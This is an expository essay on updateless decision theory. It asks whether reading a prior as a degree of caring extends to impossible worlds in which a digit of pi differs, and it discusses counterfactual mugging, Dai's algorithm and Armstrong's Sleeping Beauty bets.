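# Whether prior probability as a degree of caring extends to mathematical facts

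## Prior probability as a degree of caring, and coins decided by mathematics

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to its choice. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies how good the result would be in each possible world (its utility) by the probability of that world, and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the largest total. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it has observed anything. As evidence comes in, a standard agent drops the worlds that the evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one.

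In 2009 contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, began to develop decision theories in which an agent does not update on what it observes. Such an agent chooses a policy, a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation. It judges the policy by its prior weights and keeps to it whatever it sees later. This makes it hard to say what the prior weights mean. An agent that has watched a coin land tails and still gives weight to heads can hardly be expressing a belief about how the coin landed. Some of the theories' developers answered that the weight measures how much the agent cares about what happens in a given world. They and their critics have since disagreed about which worlds an agent can care about in this way, and in particular about whether these include worlds in which some mathematical truth is false.

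### Four readings of probability

Wei Dai, whose 2009 proposal came to be called updateless decision theory, set out the caring reading in a short post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). Dai starts from the idea that probabilities are weights on possible world-histories and asks what the weights could mean. He gives four answers that he had considered or held at some time, and describes the problem he saw with each.

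On the mainstream view, only one possible world is real, and a probability is a belief about which one it is. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so anyone who is alive must have been very lucky. And we know nothing about the process that made one world real, so we have no basis for assigning the probabilities.

Suppose instead that all possible worlds are real, and that a probability is a belief about which of them one is in. Before any observation there is no reason to favour one world over another, but they cannot all get the same weight if there is one for every integer, as Dai imagines in the comments. The weights must add up to one, and the total is infinite if each world has the same positive weight and zero if each has weight zero. Some worlds therefore have to count for more than others, and nothing explains which.

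A probability might also measure how real a world is, if worlds can be more or less real. People who hold this view call this degree of reality "measure" or "reality fluid". Dai objects, much as before, that it seems arbitrary which worlds get more of the fluid, and that an agent that has observed nothing has no information about how it was distributed.

The remaining answer is that all possible worlds are real and a probability represents how much one cares about each. The choice of which worlds to care about more is just as arbitrary, but Dai suggests that this may be less of a problem because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He also describes this answer less favorably, as adding another hard problem to those already labeled "values", where it may never be solved.

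The complaint against all four is that they are arbitrary, and Dai argues that this is unavoidable. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any definite prior contains information. His example is the universal distribution, which treats the world's history as the output of a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) fed with random bits, and so gives more weight to histories that a short program can produce. There are many universal Turing machines, and they disagree about which programs are short, so whoever writes the distribution down has to choose one. Dai considers whether the information could have come from evolution, which has built some useful expectations into human genes, but finds that this only moves the question back. If those expectations deserve trust, it is because evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating, which needs a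 prior of its own.

Dai leans towards the caring reading mainly because it is "the most tolerant of arbitrariness". A preference with no further grounds is not defective in the way that a belief with no grounds is. This argument shows only that the reading suffers least from a difficulty common to all four readings, and it gives little independent reason to think that probabilities are degrees of care. Dai also argues that the reading fits updateless decision theory, and he takes ordinary updating to be an approximation of that theory that works in most situations. A more recent essay, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, names Dai among its influences, goes through possible definitions of probability again, and concludes that they do not really work.

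In the comments under Dai's post, one reader asked whether a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste if the weights are a matter of taste. Another question was why one shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything turns out well. The reply was that choosing the initial weights becomes a matter for moral philosophy rather than rationality, as choosing a utility function already is, and that beliefs and decisions then follow lawfully from the weights. Nobody makes life better by rewriting their utility function to give everything infinite value, and rewriting the prior would be the same mistake. The discussion also included a thought experiment in which someone proves beyond doubt that all possible worlds are real. A reader who would not then start putting all their money into lottery tickets presumably already cares more about simple, orderly worlds. This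 is a fair reply to the charge that caring weights permit anything, though it appeals to the cares people happen to have and would not move somebody whose cares were different.

A caring weight applies to a whole world, so an agent with a high weight on a world minds more about whatever happens there, good or bad. For a fair coin, an agent with equal weights minds equally about its selves that see heads and its selves that see tails. One commenter found it bizarre to read probability as caring, because a person who cares about living until tomorrow does not thereby assign probability zero to dying tonight. But that person cares about an outcome, which is a matter of utility rather than of the weight on a world.

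### How a weight can move between probability and utility

The caring reading is available because expected utility multiplies the two quantities together, and the choice depends only on the product. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the algebra. Let s stand for a possible state of the world, p(s) for its probability, f for an option that yields the payoff f(s) in that state, and u for utility. Let q be any other assignment of probabilities that gives no state zero. Then

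Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)).

We can treat the fraction in brackets as part of the utility, which then depends on the state as well as the payoff. This doesn't change any option's total, so the ranking of the options and every choice stay the same.

Baccelli illustrates this with an agent that is indifferent between two bets. One pays x if an event happens and y if it does not, and the other swaps the payoffs. The usual conclusion is that the agent gives the event probability 1/2. But the agent would also be indifferent if it gave the event probability 1/3 and its failure 2/3, provided that payoffs count for 3/2 of their ordinary utility when the event happens and 3/4 when it does not, since 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 both equal 1/2. Someone who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell whether it considers the event as likely as not, or considers it less likely but cares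 more about the payoffs if it happens.

Baccelli sees this as an obstacle for economists and philosophers who hope to infer beliefs from behaviour. He argues that it is narrower than his colleagues had thought, because other models of choice are less vulnerable to it than expected utility is. He does not conclude that agents have no beliefs, and an agent might well know by introspection which part of the product is probability and which is utility. The algebra allows probabilities to be redescribed as degrees of caring, but the redescription reproduces every choice of an expected-utility maximiser, so anyone who prefers it needs some other reason.

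The shuffling works only where neither assignment is zero, and Baccelli assumes that no state has zero probability. A state whose product is zero stays at zero however one divides the factors. So if a world where arithmetic fails has probability zero because no such world could be real, calling that zero a degree of caring does not make it larger. An agent that gives such a world any weight must start with a positive weight for it, and the algebra does not determine whether it should.

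### Choosing a policy without updating

LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, or mapping from observations to actions, across all world-histories, weighted by the agent's prior beliefs. Under the older causal and evidential decision theories, the agent instead picks the best action at the moment of acting, using its updated beliefs. Dai described an algorithm along updateless lines in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), some months before his post on probabilities.

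The two ways of choosing usually agree. Suppose an agent's action after seeing tails affects only worlds where it sees tails, and likewise for every other observation. The value of a policy is then a total of separate sums, one for each possible observation, and the agent can maximise each sum separately. Updating on tails divides the value of every option in the tails sum by the prior probability of tails. This doesn't change how the options rank, so the agent chooses the same action whether or not it updates.

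They differ when an action in one situation affects what happens in a world where the agent observes something else. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a thought experiment that isolates this effect. Omega, who is honest and reliably predicts choices, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega offers this deal only once, and the agent will never see Omega again.

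| Policy | Heads (weight 0.5) | Tails (weight 0.5) | Value by the prior weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If dollars count as utility, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates on tails considers only the tails outcome, where paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent pays. With advance notice, even the agent that updates would want to commit to paying. Nesov suggests it could sign a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down. He then rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss.

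Paying seems less strange if the prior is a degree of caring. If the 0.5 on heads were a belief about how the coin fell, an agent that kept it after hearing "tails" would be ignoring the evidence. But learning which world one is in gives no such reason to stop caring about another. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the mugging as a decision that affects a heads universe and a tails universe of equal weight, where agreeing to pay wins more overall and learning which universe one is in changes nothing. As in Baccelli's example, a factor can also move between the prior and the value of a dollar. If heads gets 1/3 and tails 2/3, and dollars count for 3/2 in the heads world and 3/4 in the tails world, the policy of paying is still worth 5,000 − 50 = $4,950.

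This leaves the agent with two quantities where it used to have one. A commenter under Dai's post imagined an altruist who still cares about the heads worlds after learning that its own world is not one of them. The altruist would surely still say, with near certainty, that the coin fell tails in its own world, and if probability is caring, it is unclear what that near certainty measures. The commenter guessed that a probability reflects both how much the agent cares about a world and how much it thinks its actions can influence that world. If so, the altruist may still care about the heads worlds as much as before, and have changed only its view of where its actions have effects. In the mugging, Omega's prediction extends those effects to a world that the agent knows it is not in.

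A commenter on Nesov's post showed how much the prior weights matter by inventing a rival to Omega. "No-mega" gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let p be the prior weight on meeting No-mega and 1 − p the weight on meeting Omega. With Nesov's sums, paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying wins as long as p is below about 0.33. Most people would put p far lower once told that the being in front of them is Omega. But a strictly updateless agent cannot use that information to reset its weights. To pay, it must already have weighted Omega's world more heavily, and on the caring reading that weighting depends on what the agent cares about.

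Nesov added a postscript stipulating that the coin is deterministic. Even on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different outcomes happen in different branches of reality, the coin lands tails in nearly all branches. So at most a negligible fraction of the agent's copies in other branches receive the $10,000. If the universe had started slightly differently, though, the coin would have landed heads, and a full description of that world would contain no contradiction. It is therefore a possible world in the ordinary sense, and on Dai's fourth reading, under which all possible worlds are real, it is also a real one.

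### A coin that mathematics decides

In September 2009 Nesov replaced the coin toss with a mathematical fact. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega checks the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8, and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would give up $100 on an even digit. Later discussions mostly use the millionth digit, as *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) does. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss is a logical coin. Here, an even digit stands for tails and an odd one for heads, and the digit in the story is even.

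An agent that has not yet calculated the parity can predict it no better than the toss of a fair coin. This is logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about a claim that mathematics settles but the agent has not worked out. The Alignment Forum's entry *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of the googolth digit of pi, where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Intuitively, the probability that the digit is odd is 0.5, although the rules of logic determine the answer.

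Assigning 0.5 to the digit being even is hard to reconcile with probability theory, which requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1 and imply that the digit is even, then "the digit is even" must also have probability 1, and an agent that assigns it 0.5 has broken the rule. One commenter on the 2012 post made this point and expected the right treatment of logical uncertainty to turn out not quite Bayesian. Another answered that the assignment is consistent given what the agent knows and becomes inconsistent only once the agent has done the calculation, just as an early physicist did nothing improper by trusting Newton. Both can be right, because the first commenter is describing an ideal reasoner that sees every consequence of its axioms at once, while the second is describing an agent with limited time.

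The logical coin is troublesome when the agent fixes its policy before it can compute the millionth digit but can compute it by the time Omega asks. When the agent fixes its policy, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, as in the table. When Omega asks, the agent has a proof that the digit is even, and it would lose $100 by paying. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes this as a conflict between two agents. A weak agent that has to write a stronger successor will want the successor to pay, but the successor may find the digit as obvious as 1 = 1.

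This case differs from the physical mugging in the status of the world where the agent collects $10,000. With a physical coin, that world may be a real branch if the coin is quantum, and is at least a consistent alternative if the coin is deterministic. With the logical coin it is neither. No consistent world contains a millionth digit of pi with the other parity, because the digit follows from what pi is and does not depend on how the universe began. If the digit is even, a description of a world where it is odd contains a contradiction, whether or not anybody has found it. Such a description is an impossible world, a described situation in which some mathematical truth is false. Omega's offer, "if the digit had been odd, I would have paid", is then a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is mathematically impossible.

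The difficulty depends on Omega consulting one fixed digit of pi. Nesov observes that if the digit's position is a random variable, so that Omega might have asked about the 10,001st digit (a 5) instead of the 10,000th, then the choice of position is perfectly analogous to a coin toss. The alternative is then a consistent world in which Omega looked up a different digit, and nobody has to imagine pi being different.

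On three of Dai's four readings, an impossible world gets no weight once the agent has done the mathematics. It cannot be the one real world, nobody can be located in it, and it would be odd to say that it has a small share of reality. The caring reading is less clear. As Dai wrote it, the agent cares about possible worlds, all of which are real, and that wording leaves out impossible ones. But he preferred this reading because values may be arbitrary, and that reason does not exclude impossible worlds. A person who may care about any world, without further grounds, might care about one where the digit is odd. One of the earliest commenters on his post questioned the word "possible", writing that it carries a lot of hidden baggage, since many things seem possible only because we have not seen all the consequences of what we know.

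The 2012 post argues that if updateless agents should treat logical uncertainty like other uncertainty, their designer has to give them a "logical prior" over mathematical statements. This prior would encode the designer's "logical degrees of caring", and the agents would have to follow it forever. The post calls this startling. It asks whether, after calculating that 2 + 2 = 4, one should really keep caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 and accept bargains that help one's copies there. From inside the algorithm, Omega's request looks much like a demand for $100 on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4.

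The literature contains four positions on whether it makes sense to care at all about what happens in a world that mathematics rules out, and whether an agent should give up $100 for the sake of one. One view is that caring attaches to worlds, or to the programs that generate them, while a separate part of the agent handles doubt about mathematics with ordinary probabilities. Dai's 2009 algorithm is an example. Others hold that caring stops at what mathematics rules out, so the odd-digit world gives the agent no reason to pay. A third view is that caring extends to impossible worlds, and that an agent that would have taken the bet before the calculation should honour it afterwards. Finally, some writers think that the agent should pay, or at least often should, for reasons that lie entirely within possible worlds.

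## Where Dai and Armstrong place caring and where they place mathematical doubt

An updateless agent facing a logical coin may not know which of many worlds it is in, and it may not have worked out what mathematics implies about those worlds. Dai's 2009 algorithm handles the first kind of doubt with fixed caring weights and the second with beliefs that change as the agent calculates. Dai did not claim to have found the right treatment of mathematical doubt.

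### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y, which is its decision. Choosing well requires knowing what would follow from returning Y instead of another output, Z.

Dai first considers how the output of S affects other computations. If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S on X will then run differently than if it had received Z. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain a routine that always gives the same answers as S. So if Omega predicts the agent by running an equivalent program, the agent's output also determines Omega's prediction. Dai then treats the physical universe as another program that runs S somewhere inside it. This is a world program,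 and its run is the history of that world.

Since the agent may not know which program its universe is, the designer gives it a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over vectors ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. Each Ei is an execution history of Pi, a complete record of one way that program might run. U therefore scores what happens in all the listed worlds together.

Often what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in the others. Dai notes that its preferences then reduce to a probability distribution over the programs plus a separate utility function for each program. A footnote to *UDT agents as deontologists*, a forum post that Tyrrell McAllister wrote in 2010, puts this special case as

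U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = Σ pr(Pi) · ui(Ei).

The numbers pr(Pi) are the caring weights. They are part of the utility function, and McAllister describes them as "baked in" when the agent is created.

Caring weights are a special case in Dai's scheme, which also allows preferences that do not split up like this. In an example from the forum, an agent can have either four chocolate bars in world program P1 and none in P2, or one bar in each. An agent that cares about the total prefers the first option, and acts as if each program had a prior probability of 1/2. An agent that cares about the product prefers the second, since 1 × 1 is more than 4 × 0. That agent's preferences are hard to read as weights on two separate worlds, because the value of a bar in one world depends on how many bars there are in the other.

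The agent must still work out how the programs run, and it cannot work out everything. Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that somehow forms beliefs about the consequences of each choice. For every possible output Y, the subroutine supplies a probability distribution P_Y over the vectors of histories. S then returns the output with the largest value of

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩),

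where the sum runs over all the vectors.

Dai does not say how the intuition works, and he describes mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. The formula assumes that maximising expected utility is the right way to deal with this uncertainty, and he calls the assumption "a temporary placeholder until that problem is solved". So although the algorithm separates caring from mathematical belief, Dai does not argue that they must be separate.

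His first example is the counterfactual mugging. He writes it as a program that takes the result of the coin flip as input, and gives each of the two runs a weight of 0.5 in the agent's goal. Paying is better by the same $4,950 as before.

The agent still needs mathematical intuition here to judge whether Omega's prediction depends on its output. Dai requires only that paying make a prediction of payment more likely by a large enough margin. With these sums, any margin above one percentage point is enough, because paying costs 0.5 × $100 = $50 and each percentage point added to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth 0.5 × $10,000 × 0.01 = $50.

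Another of Dai's examples shows that an agent with fixed weights can still learn from what it sees. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to give a probability that each ball drawn will be red. The world program takes a number that encodes the order of the balls, and the agent cares equally about every order. If the first ball is red, the agent's best answer for the second is 4/9, the same as if it had updated, even though its weights have not changed. This is because its answer after seeing red affects only the runs in which red came first, and the next ball is red in 4/9 of those runs.

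### Histories that cannot occur

A program whose inputs are all fixed has only one true history, which follows from its code just as the digits of pi follow from the definition of pi. But U must also assign values to vectors that contain other histories of the same program, because the agent does not know in advance which history is true. So Dai's agent already has preferences about impossible worlds, in the sense that it ranks histories that none of its programs could produce. These rankings stop affecting the decision only when mathematical intuition gives those histories a probability of zero.

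McAllister's formal write-up in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* requires whoever specifies the algorithm to list, for each program, the histories that it "might produce (so far as the algorithm or its writers know)". The range of histories therefore depends on what somebody knows. Suppose the millionth digit of pi is even, as in the story of the logical coin. A designer who had computed the digit could leave out the histories in which it is odd, while a designer who had not would include them.

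The agent's own decision raises the same issue. S is a fixed algorithm, so it can return only one output on a given input. When it considers the alternatives, it assigns probabilities to histories in which it returns an output that it does not actually return. Such an agent would have nothing to compare if it refused to consider anything impossible. But it can rank an impossible history while deciding without continuing to care about that history once it has a proof that the history is impossible.

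The mugging is easy to write as a program with a logical coin, though Dai's 2009 post does not do so. A single world program computes the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the program asks S for $100. If it is odd, the program pays S $10,000, provided Omega's predictor predicts that S would pay on an even digit. Before the agent calculates the digit, its intuition might assign equal probability to the even and odd histories.

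| | Physical coin | Logical coin |
|---|---|---|
| World programs | Two, one for each side of the coin | One, which computes the digit |
| Where the two 0.5s belong | In the utility function, as caring weights | In mathematical intuition, as beliefs |
| Gain from paying, before the result is known | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Gain from paying, once the agent sees tails or proves the digit even | $4,950 | −$100 |

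Seeing tails does not change the utility function, so the agent still pays. A proof that the digit is even changes P_Y, which then puts all its probability on histories where the digit is even. The utility function still counts the $10,000 the agent receives in the history where the digit is odd and Omega pays, but the formula multiplies that value by zero, so the agent refuses. Before the calculation, it would have valued a binding promise to pay at $4,950. Because of this reversal, some writers demand that mathematical doubt be frozen along with the caring weights.

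The last entry for the logical coin assumes that the agent consults its mathematical intuition again after it has the proof. It is less clear that the agent would do so under UDT1.1, a revision by Dai that McAllister describes. While the original algorithm chooses an output for the input it has received, UDT1.1 chooses a whole policy, f. Its mathematical intuition gives the probability of each vector of histories if the agent were to implement f, and this calculation does not depend on the input. McAllister notes that once the algorithm has found the best policy, it needs no further calculation as long as it remembers the result.

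Such an agent will pay if it finds its policy before it can compute the digit and keeps to it. If it looks for a policy only when Omega appears, and can compute the digit by then, it will refuse, even though the formula is the same. Dai described the agent as receiving its input, putting it aside, and only then searching through the policies. This suggests refusal, because putting the input aside keeps the agent's observations out of the choice but doesn't make it forget any mathematics.

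A commenter on *UDT agents as deontologists* took the opposite view, that an updateless agent goes on maximising over worlds with every possible value of the "zillionth" digit of pi even after it knows the digit. This is true of an agent that settled its policy early, but not of one that recalculates with better mathematics.

The same commenter observed that most of these worlds are missing from the Level IV multiverse, the physicist Max Tegmark's name for a reality in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai had suggested this multiverse as the default setting for a general decision theory. He argued that we cannot rule out that all mathematical structures are real, or that we have preferences about them whether or not they are. He proposed that an agent's preferences might then be a utility function over combinations of sentences in set theory. Such a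 combination could include the sentence "the millionth digit of pi is odd", but if the digit is even, as in the story, no structure in the multiverse makes that sentence true. Caring about everything that exists mathematically therefore does not entail caring about the odd-digit world.

### Whether a possible world is a program or a history

Forum contributors disagreed about which part of Dai's formalism corresponds to a possible world. McAllister's post began from the usual picture, in which the agent always cares about each world according to how probable it seemed to the agent's builders. He took the worlds to be programs. Nesov criticised this, and McAllister added a footnote limiting his post to utility functions with separate weights pr(Pi). McAllister also noted that, as far as he knew, Dai had discussed the meaning of worlds' probabilities only for such utility functions.

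In the exchange under the post, the other side argued that Dai had written of weights on world-histories, and that histories get their probabilities from mathematical intuition. The participants came to agree that, in the formalism, different programs represent uncertainty about what the agent will observe and where it is located, while different histories of one program represent logical uncertainty about that program. They did not agree on how to use the words, and a participant in a discussion the following year argued that it is more natural to match possible worlds with histories.

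Whether possible worlds are programs or histories matters to the caring reading, although one participant thought that the remaining dispute was mostly semantic. If possible worlds are programs, the caring weights are the pr(Pi), and a false history of a program has no caring weight of its own. If they are histories, their weights include the probabilities that mathematical intuition supplies. Calling those weights degrees of caring would extend caring to impossible worlds, and an agent would care less about a world each time it proved something that counts against it. The program reading fits the 2009 algorithm better, since Dai gives the agent a list of programs to care about and describes the intuition as forming beliefs. His later post on probabilities refers to world-histories, which leaves room for the history reading.

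The distinction between programs and histories is also less clear than it seems. One commenter pointed out that a list of programs can be rewritten as a single program that takes an extra parameter. McAllister thought the intuition could handle incomplete knowledge of what a program is, although calling the intuition specifically mathematical would then make less sense. The 0.5 for a physical coin could therefore go on either side of the distinction.

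In a deterministic universe, a program that contains the exact starting conditions also computes how a coin lands, so within that program the toss is as much a mathematical fact as a digit of pi. The designer can still list another program, with slightly different starting conditions, in which the coin lands the other way, but no program can compute pi correctly and get a different digit. This gives the divided position a principled way to distinguish the coin toss from the digit of pi, but only if the agent cares about a range of programs and not just the one that matches its own universe.

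Mathematical intuition also can't be just another quantity that the designer chooses. This came up when Dai described a problem that the original algorithm seemed unable to solve. A world program runs the agent twice, with input 1 and then with input 2. Each run outputs A or B, and each gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. An algorithm that treats the two inputs alike gives the same output both times and gets nothing, so Dai moved to choosing whole policies.

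McAllister replied that the original algorithm succeeds if its intuition has the right values. If the intuition is certain on input 1 that A leads to differing outputs and B to matching ones, and certain of the reverse on input 2, then the first run outputs A and the second outputs B. The objection was that he had picked the intuition to produce the answer he wanted, and that the same method could make an agent do anything, including the worst thing available. McAllister then proposed conditions that an intuition should meet, such as being accurate about the result of the output the algorithm actually gives, and found that they were enough to select a successful intuition in this simple problem. He suspected that harder problems would need something far more subtle. If the intuition's numbers are to count as beliefs, something other than the behaviour they produce must make them right or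 wrong, and Dai's algorithm doesn't specify what.

In the post, McAllister himself wanted to avoid the idea of caring about other worlds altogether. He suggested viewing the agent as a deontologist, someone for whom an act is right because it follows a rule. The agent cares only about whether its act maximises a fixed function, and the prior weights in that function no longer express any belief. It can regard the heads world as ruled out by what it has learned and still judge that paying was right. The function could include an odd-digit world as easily as a heads world. Other contributors complained that one could describe any possible agent this way. That complaint is fair here, because the description gives a designer no reason to include or exclude either world.

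### Armstrong's bets for Sleeping Beauty

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, instead moves part of the problem of self-locating belief, which is belief about who or when one is, into the agent's values. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday after a fair coin toss. If the coin landed heads, she wakes on Monday only. If tails, she wakes on Monday, takes a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wakes again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the awakenings apart. "Halfers" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3.

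Armstrong puts that dispute aside and asks what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She knows she will make the same choice at every awakening, because she will be in the same state of mind. If she pays £x for each coupon, she gains £(1 − x) per awakening on tails and loses £x on heads. Armstrong calls her Monday and Tuesday selves copies, and whether the bet is good depends on how she combines their gains.

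If she adds up the gains, the tails world counts twice:

½ · 2(1 − x) + ½ · (−x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive when x is below 2/3. If she averages the gains within each world, the expected value is

½ · (1 − x) + ½ · (−x) = ½ − x,

and she should pay no more than 1/2. The Beauty who adds bets as a thirder would, and the Beauty who averages bets as a halfer would, yet both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for the coin.

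The price can also fall between 1/2 and 2/3. If Beauty averages over her copies and Ω other people, setting her expected gain to zero in Armstrong's formulas gives a top price of (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). That is 1/2 when there is nobody else, about 0.57 with one other person, and close to 2/3 with a large population. A selfish Beauty's price depends on what she counts as herself. Armstrong illustrates this with two otherwise identical agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who both exist on tails while only one exists on heads. If Sleeping Beauty values whichever agent exists on heads, she pays up to 1/2. If she gives no value to a heads world that contains only Snow White, she pays up to 2/3.

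The effect can be enormous. Armstrong considers a case where the universe is either small, with one philosopher, or vastly larger, with a trillion trillion of them, and physics favours neither. A selfish philosopher will bet on the large universe only at even odds. One who adds up everybody's welfare will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all the others in the large universe make the same bet.

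Armstrong, however, never describes the prior as a degree of caring. He moves only the weighting of copies into the agent's values, meaning how much each copy's gain counts and whether to add or average the gains. He leaves the probabilities of the worlds as probabilities. Under his definition of anthropic decision theory, the agent maximises expected utility with "the standard non-anthropic probabilities of the various worlds", which he explains in a footnote as the judgement of an outsider who does not exist within any of the worlds. He comes closest to Dai in another footnote, where he remarks that the theory can be phrased with various probability assignments and that none of them is fundamental, but he does not say that the assignments measure care. The algebra that Baccelli sets out would let him move the coin's 1/2 into the utilities too, but he has no need to.

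Armstrong does not discuss mathematical uncertainty either. Suppose that Beauty wakes once if the millionth digit of pi is odd and twice if it is even, and that the coupon pays £1 if it is even. If the outsider has not computed the digit and gives each parity probability 1/2, the most Beauty should pay is again £2/3 if she adds and £1/2 if she averages. If the outsider knows that the digit is even, she should pay anything up to £1 in either case. Armstrong's definition does not specify how much mathematics the outsider knows. With a fair coin he could rely on probabilities that all observers agree on, but people who have done different amounts of calculation will not agree about a digit.

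The coupon causes no problem even if Beauty can compute the digit when she wakes. Once she has proved that the digit is even, her Sunday self would be glad for her to buy at any price below £1. A problem arises when a payment in one case depends on what she would do in the other, as in the mugging. To create that dependence here, we can remove the extra awakening and have Omega ask Beauty for her money if the digit is even.

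One of Armstrong's principles holds that an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her later self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. After proving that the digit is even, Beauty remembers Sunday and has the same preferences, so on a literal reading a Sunday commitment to pay still holds. Another principle requires the same decision in any two problems with identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities. It makes the digit equivalent to the coin if the outsider gives each parity probability 1/2, but it does not apply if the outsider gives the even digit probability 1. Without a Sunday commitment, Beauty should pay Omega in the first case and refuse in the second, and Armstrong gives no rule for choosing between the two probability assignments.

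## The case that caring stops at what mathematics rules out

Once Dai's 2009 agent has proved that the millionth digit of pi is even, it refuses to pay Omega, because its formula multiplies the value of the odd-digit history by zero. The formula explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. In LessWrong discussions in 2012, Nesov and other contributors gave reasons to think the agent is right to refuse, because a world that mathematics rules out gives it nothing to care about. They still wanted the agent to be able to pay when Omega tosses an ordinary coin, so they had to explain why the two cases differ.

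The case needs more than the principle that an agent should ignore impossible outcomes. That principle, which appears in the title of Oesterheld's (2017) *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, seems easy to accept, but a reader pointed out in the LessWrong comments on the post that what counts as impossible depends on what one knows. In the counterfactual mugging, winning the large prize becomes impossible only once the agent knows how the coin fell. The reader suggested limiting the principle to outcomes that are impossible at the time of the decision. An agent that ignored all of those would refuse to pay Omega whether the coin was physical or mathematical, so the amended principle doesn't distinguish mathematical facts from empirical ones.

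Ignoring the impossible can also be dangerous. A reply quoted in *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* borrows an example from the AI researcher Gary Drescher. A rational person who has never walked into a street while seeing traffic in it might reason that they cannot do so, that the traffic therefore cannot hit them, and that they should cross. The writer concludes that decision theory must consider impossible things, and *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* likewise presents counterpossibles as necessary for agents that are part of the world they reason about. But the accident is impossible only because of what the agent decides, as are the outputs that Dai's algorithm considers and does not return. The digit of pi is the same whatever the agent decides. The case for refusing therefore concerns outcomes that mathematics excludes independently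 of the agent's choice.

### Statements and the structures they describe

The 2012 post on logical priors suggested giving an agent a prior over mathematical statements, to record its designer's "logical degrees of caring". One commenter replied that this seems like a type error, a programmer's term for using one kind of object where another is required. A mathematical structure is a collection of objects with relations among them, such as the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A statement refers to the structures of which it is true. The commenter wrote that statements belong to the agent's map, and that an agent should care about the territory. Caring about physics extends naturally to caring about abstract structures, but not to caring about the sentences that describe them. Similarly, someone who cares about the people of a town need not worry about the residents of a street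 that appears on the map through a misprint.

The commenter allowed that an agent might have a prior over structures and use statements to write it down. Under such a prior, "the millionth digit of pi is odd" gets no weight if the digit is even. A finite calculation determines the digit, and the result holds in every structure that satisfies the usual axioms of arithmetic, so the statement would be true in none of them.

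The objection allows weights on some mathematical claims. The other standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite sets. If those axioms are consistent, the principle holds in some structures and fails in others, and an agent could care about both kinds. The objection does exclude weights on claims that mathematics refutes, and one side of a logical coin is always such a claim.

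A designer who wanted to include the odd-digit world could not avoid the objection by putting weights on histories instead of statements. Dai's utility function already assigns values to histories that none of the agent's programs could produce, and a history in which Omega's computer prints an odd digit and pays out is a well-defined mathematical object. But if pi's digit is even, that history is a record of a computer making a mistake. An agent that cares about it cares about a world with a faulty computer, where pi is the same as everywhere else. The type-error objection is strong because any definite object the designer finds for the agent to care about turns out not to be a world in which the digit is odd.

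### Learning where one is and learning which worlds there are

Nesov explained the difference between the two coins by what the agent learns from each. Suppose an agent opens a box and finds it empty. The box is empty in some of the worlds the agent cares about and full in others. The agent has learned that it is in one of the empty-box worlds, but it has learned nothing new about the full-box worlds, which are unchanged. Nesov called this kind of ignorance indexical, meaning that it concerns the agent's own location among the worlds.

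Suppose the agent uses a calculator to find a digit of pi. Working calculators show the same digit in every world, so the agent learns something about all of them. It may also learn that some worlds it had considered never existed. Learning its location doesn't change the collection of worlds, so an updateless agent has no reason to value its strategy differently. But after a proof, it may find that it has been valuing the strategy over the wrong collection. Nesov compares this to uncertainty about values, because settling a mathematical question can settle what the agent's utility function is. On this view, the odd-digit world in which Omega pays was a possible object of the agent's concern that mathematics ruled out.

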